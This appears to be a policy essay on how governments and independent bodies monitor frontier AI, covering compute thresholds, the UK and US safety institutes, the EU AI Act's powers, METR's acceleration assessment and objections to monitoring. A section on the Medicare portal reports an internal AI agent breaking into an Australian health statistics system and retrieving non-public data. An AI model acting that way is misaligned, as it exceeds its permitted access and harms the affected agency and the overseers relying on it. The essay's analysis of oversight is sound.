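Lawmakers have concentrated on one of the inputs in the 2021 paper, compute, which developers can estimate before training. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as Meta's own figure.

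In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to inform the US government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Llama 3.1 would not have reached. They had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed a rule for regular quarterly reports. California's law uses the same threshold, so the state now collects some of the information the federal government had sought.

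The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this level poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, and has further duties, including the incident reports under Article 55. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

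A threshold is simple to apply, but it becomes less informative over time because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. A count of training operations also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it runs, which affects what it can do. Thresholds also cover less than the 2021 pilot on inputs, because a list of large training runs shows only part of who controls compute and nothing about talent or data.

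### Advice to the UK government

In a July 2023 study, the Ada Lovelace Institute applied the 2021 proposal to the UK. It urged the government to start small pilot projects immediately, including a national public repository of harms and failures caused by AI, regular data on compute use and demand, and advance notice of large training runs.

The institute wanted central government to leave some of the monitoring to sector regulators. A financial or medical regulator understands its own sector, and could learn about AI there through inspections, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. With general-purpose models, however, every regulator would end up assessing the same few systems and making overlapping demands of their developers. One solution the institute offered was a central body that would monitor those developers directly. It also thought good intelligence about other countries'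 progress could prevent a needless race, since governments may rush to deploy powerful systems if they wrongly believe a rival is about to do so.

The UK carried out part of this. Its AI Safety Institute, founded four months later, deals directly with developers, but companies are not required to tell it about training runs. The UK made less progress on the public repository. In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank where Whittlestone by then led AI policy work, still described the lack of an incident reporting system as a gap in British regulation.

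### Private and non-profit measurers

The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned that a government that relies on others for monitoring sees only what developers and their commercial interests allow. Whittlestone and Clark similarly predicted that privately funded bodies would fill the gap. Such bodies have become important, and they differ a good deal in who funds them and what they can see.

Stanford University's AI Index compiles an annual report on research, investment, test results and policy, mostly from public data and surveys. Its supporters have included Google and OpenAI, and Clark helped lead it for several years. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group funded largely by philanthropic grants, keeps databases of AI models and of the chips and data centres used to build and run them. When a company does not disclose a model's training compute, Epoch estimates it from published details,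 much as the 2021 paper suggested governments do.

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, which is based on its customers' conversations with Claude, its AI model. Software sorts millions of these conversations into the occupational tasks in a US Labor Department database, without staff reading them individually. In the first report, from February 2025, which Clark co-wrote, software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. In about 36 per cent of occupations, Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks. No statistics office has data like these, but they cover only one company's users, and Anthropic decides what to measure and release.

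METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies have given it free access to models. In November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it internal data. METR estimated that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

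There is a good case for such bodies because they can specialise and can keep working when a government loses interest in a subject, as the UK and US governments did with bias. They can also win a developer's trust without having the power to punish it. Although Anthropic had given METR access, METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Some evidence also supports the worry about commercial interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch built to test AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

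The METR case is harder to judge. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sound, because details of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous if others had them. The same details would also be valuable to competitors, so Anthropic's stated concern for safety and its commercial interest both favored redaction, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

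## Whether the findings reach decisions

A test result matters once it reaches someone who can act on it, such as a developer who can fix a model or a minister who can change the rules. Whittlestone and Clark worried in 2021 that a measurement body could be cut off from these people. The UK, the US and the EU connect their testers to decision-makers in quite different ways.

### The UK: influence without legal powers

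The UK institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has a short route to ministers. The government founded it to inform others, not to regulate. It would share findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, other governments and the public, and work with a unit called the Central AI Risk Function to keep the rest of government up to date.

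Findings do reach developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the UK team had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards that stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons, and that some of these reports led to fixes. It also reported that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI repaired within one business day. But developers want to fix flaws like these anyway, so these cases don't show what happens when acting on a finding would mean giving up a release.

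One of the institute's findings reached the prime minister in November 2026. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

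Burnham received the letter on 29 November and read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript that Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published. At the same hearing Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
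- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK will pursue the agreement when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and that the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

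The letter was one influence among several. Burnham also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. A recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions added to the pressure. Investigators had not yet explained the attack, but it looked AI-assisted. The institute clearly had the prime minister's attention, though, and so far this has led to a set of proposals that do not bind any developer.

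Parliament had given the institute no legal powers by early December 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published twelve days before the hearing, lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, of compulsory incident reports and of any power to stop a release. The MPs also point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. In that case, the institute can warn the company and the prime minister, but neither the institute nor the government has a power designed for the situation.

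At the end of November, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill before Parliament contained a partial remedy. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister for AI argued that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their systems (Narayan, 2026). A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment to the bill meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation.

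In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026), a critic of the plan, describes a new clause from that month in much broader terms. Smith says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier because an energy company or a data centre used its model. The power would therefore depend on where people use a model, and a very capable model that no essential service used might not be covered.

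### The US: closer to the White House and out of sight

In June 2026 the Trump administration was reported to have ordered the US centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter. The halt was not complete, since the centre still published its findings on Kimi K3, the Chinese model it tested in July with the UK institute. An American government can more easily release poor results for a Chinese model than for an American one, but a single exception does not show that the administration has a policy of doing so.

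In July Chris Fall became the centre's second director to leave since April (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In August Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped, according to ABC News. CBS News reported that the White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework by 10 September. Later that month President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied.

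Two former officials then told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is officially part of the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

Critics fear that politics will now shape the centre's findings, and that officials will tone down or withhold results that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. It needs the money, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more funding and support.

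Both could turn out to be right. Staff who brief the White House may influence policy more than staff who write public reports, and Whittlestone and Clark also wanted the core of the monitoring inside government. But several of the uses they proposed, such as ranking products so that buyers can compare them, only work if the government publishes the results. Congress and outside researchers would also need published results to notice if somebody had altered a finding. The American approach may therefore get findings directly to the people with the most power over AI without making them public.

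### The EU: a right to demand answers

The EU, unlike the UK and the US, has given its testers legal powers over the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from developers, who risk a fine if their answers are incorrect or misleading.

If the documents are not enough to determine whether a developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and may demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Under Article 93, it can act on the findings by requiring the developer to reduce a risk,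 or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the AI Office has used its powers yet, because it sends demands for information to the company, confidentiality rules protect the replies, and an informal dialogue may make a formal demand unnecessary.

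This path is complete on paper, but it is weakest at the start, in what the office can examine. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an agent that a developer runs only for its own purposes. Such an agent caused an incident in Australia in the summer of 2026.

### The Medicare portal

In June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards on the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

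Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of past agent runs | 54 |
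| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

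The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after its internal record, which supports the complaint, and a legal deadline for reporting would address that delay. It would not have helped with most of the weeks before, when OpenAI had apparently not yet noticed what its agent had done, or with the last nine days, a delay caused by the Australian government alone.

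Testing models before release would probably not have helped either, because the agent was not a product awaiting release and its task was harmless. Australia had an AI safety institute, but the institute could not see what agents were doing inside an American company and learned of the breach no earlier than the prime minister's office did. Governments have learned a fair amount about what models can do in tests, but they know much less about what developers' own agents are doing on any given day. In this case, the attacked agency had not noticed the intrusion into its own server.

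After news of the breach arrived, the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Objections to monitoring

The delay at OpenAI illustrates an objection that the economist Bronwyn Howell had raised two years earlier. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) notes that AI companies know more about their systems than their overseers do, but are themselves still finding out what those systems can do. Howell uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they cannot, and criticizes both the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 order for treating AI as a matter of risk alone. If Howell is right, officials who require risk plans may receive thorough plans that address the wrong dangers.

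This is a good argument against relying on developers' own risk assessments. It is weaker against monitoring, which Whittlestone and Clark justify as a way to reduce uncertainty rather than remove it. If developers don't fully understand their systems, outside testers may find things the developers missed, as the US centre did with ChatGPT Agent. Howell also wants to keep oversight, and asks for overseers who know the industries that use AI and can exercise judgement when the numbers aren't enough.

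The objection that testers depend on developers is harder to answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) contends that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from testers they choose. "Entirely" is an exaggeration, given what the two institutes have done, but a tester that wants to be hired again does have a reason to be lenient.

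The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, so a company could not pick a friendly auditor. Developers who opted in would pay fees to fund the system. Companies could still stay out, so the clearinghouse would share the UK institute's weakness unless Congress made membership compulsory. The proposal also responds to doubts about government testers. The federation expects recent Supreme Court decisions to leave federal agencies less independent of party politics, and events at the US centre give that expectation some support.

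Other critics accept that governments can measure AI but doubt that measurement changes much without enforcement. Developers did fix the flaws that the institutes found, and the face-analysis companies in the *Gender Shades* audit improved their products after bad publicity, with no regulator forcing them. In all these cases, the fix was a small burden compared with the embarrassment or danger of leaving the problem alone. But no developer is yet known to have given up a profitable frontier model because a public tester without legal powers advised it to. The EU's powers could provide a comparison if the Commission ever uses them against a developer that disputes its findings.

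Enforcement raises the opposite worry, that measurement is the first step towards much greater state control. Smith objects that the British clause would give ministers wide discretion after very little parliamentary debate. Smith also fears for Britain's supply of AI, nearly all of which comes from abroad. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. The UK had no frontier AI law at the time, so other rules or commercial choices must explain the British delays, but a new law could well add to them.

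Clark shares much of this fear. In the 2024 newsletter that looked back at GPT-2, Clark described policy as a ratchet, because governments rarely give up a power once they have it. This made Clark wary of licences and new bureaucracies, and Clark saw the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seems to have discouraged reactor building, as a warning. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark also had a commercial interest in avoiding licences. Clark still supported monitoring after this change of mind because it lets governments see what is happening without letting them decide who may build what.

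That distinction was easy to keep in 2021, when the monitors were supposed to work with what any customer could get. It is harder to keep for tests of unreleased models and for incidents inside companies, because a government that wants reliable access to either must be able to compel it. A law can still compel access without giving the government power over releases. California requires developers to report incidents and internal risk assessments but does not make them ask permission to release a model, whereas the EU gives the same authority the power to inspect a model and to withdraw it. Someone with Clark's fears could accept California's reporting duty and reject the EU's combined powers, but would then have to accept that a government might clearly see a danger and lack the authority to stop it.
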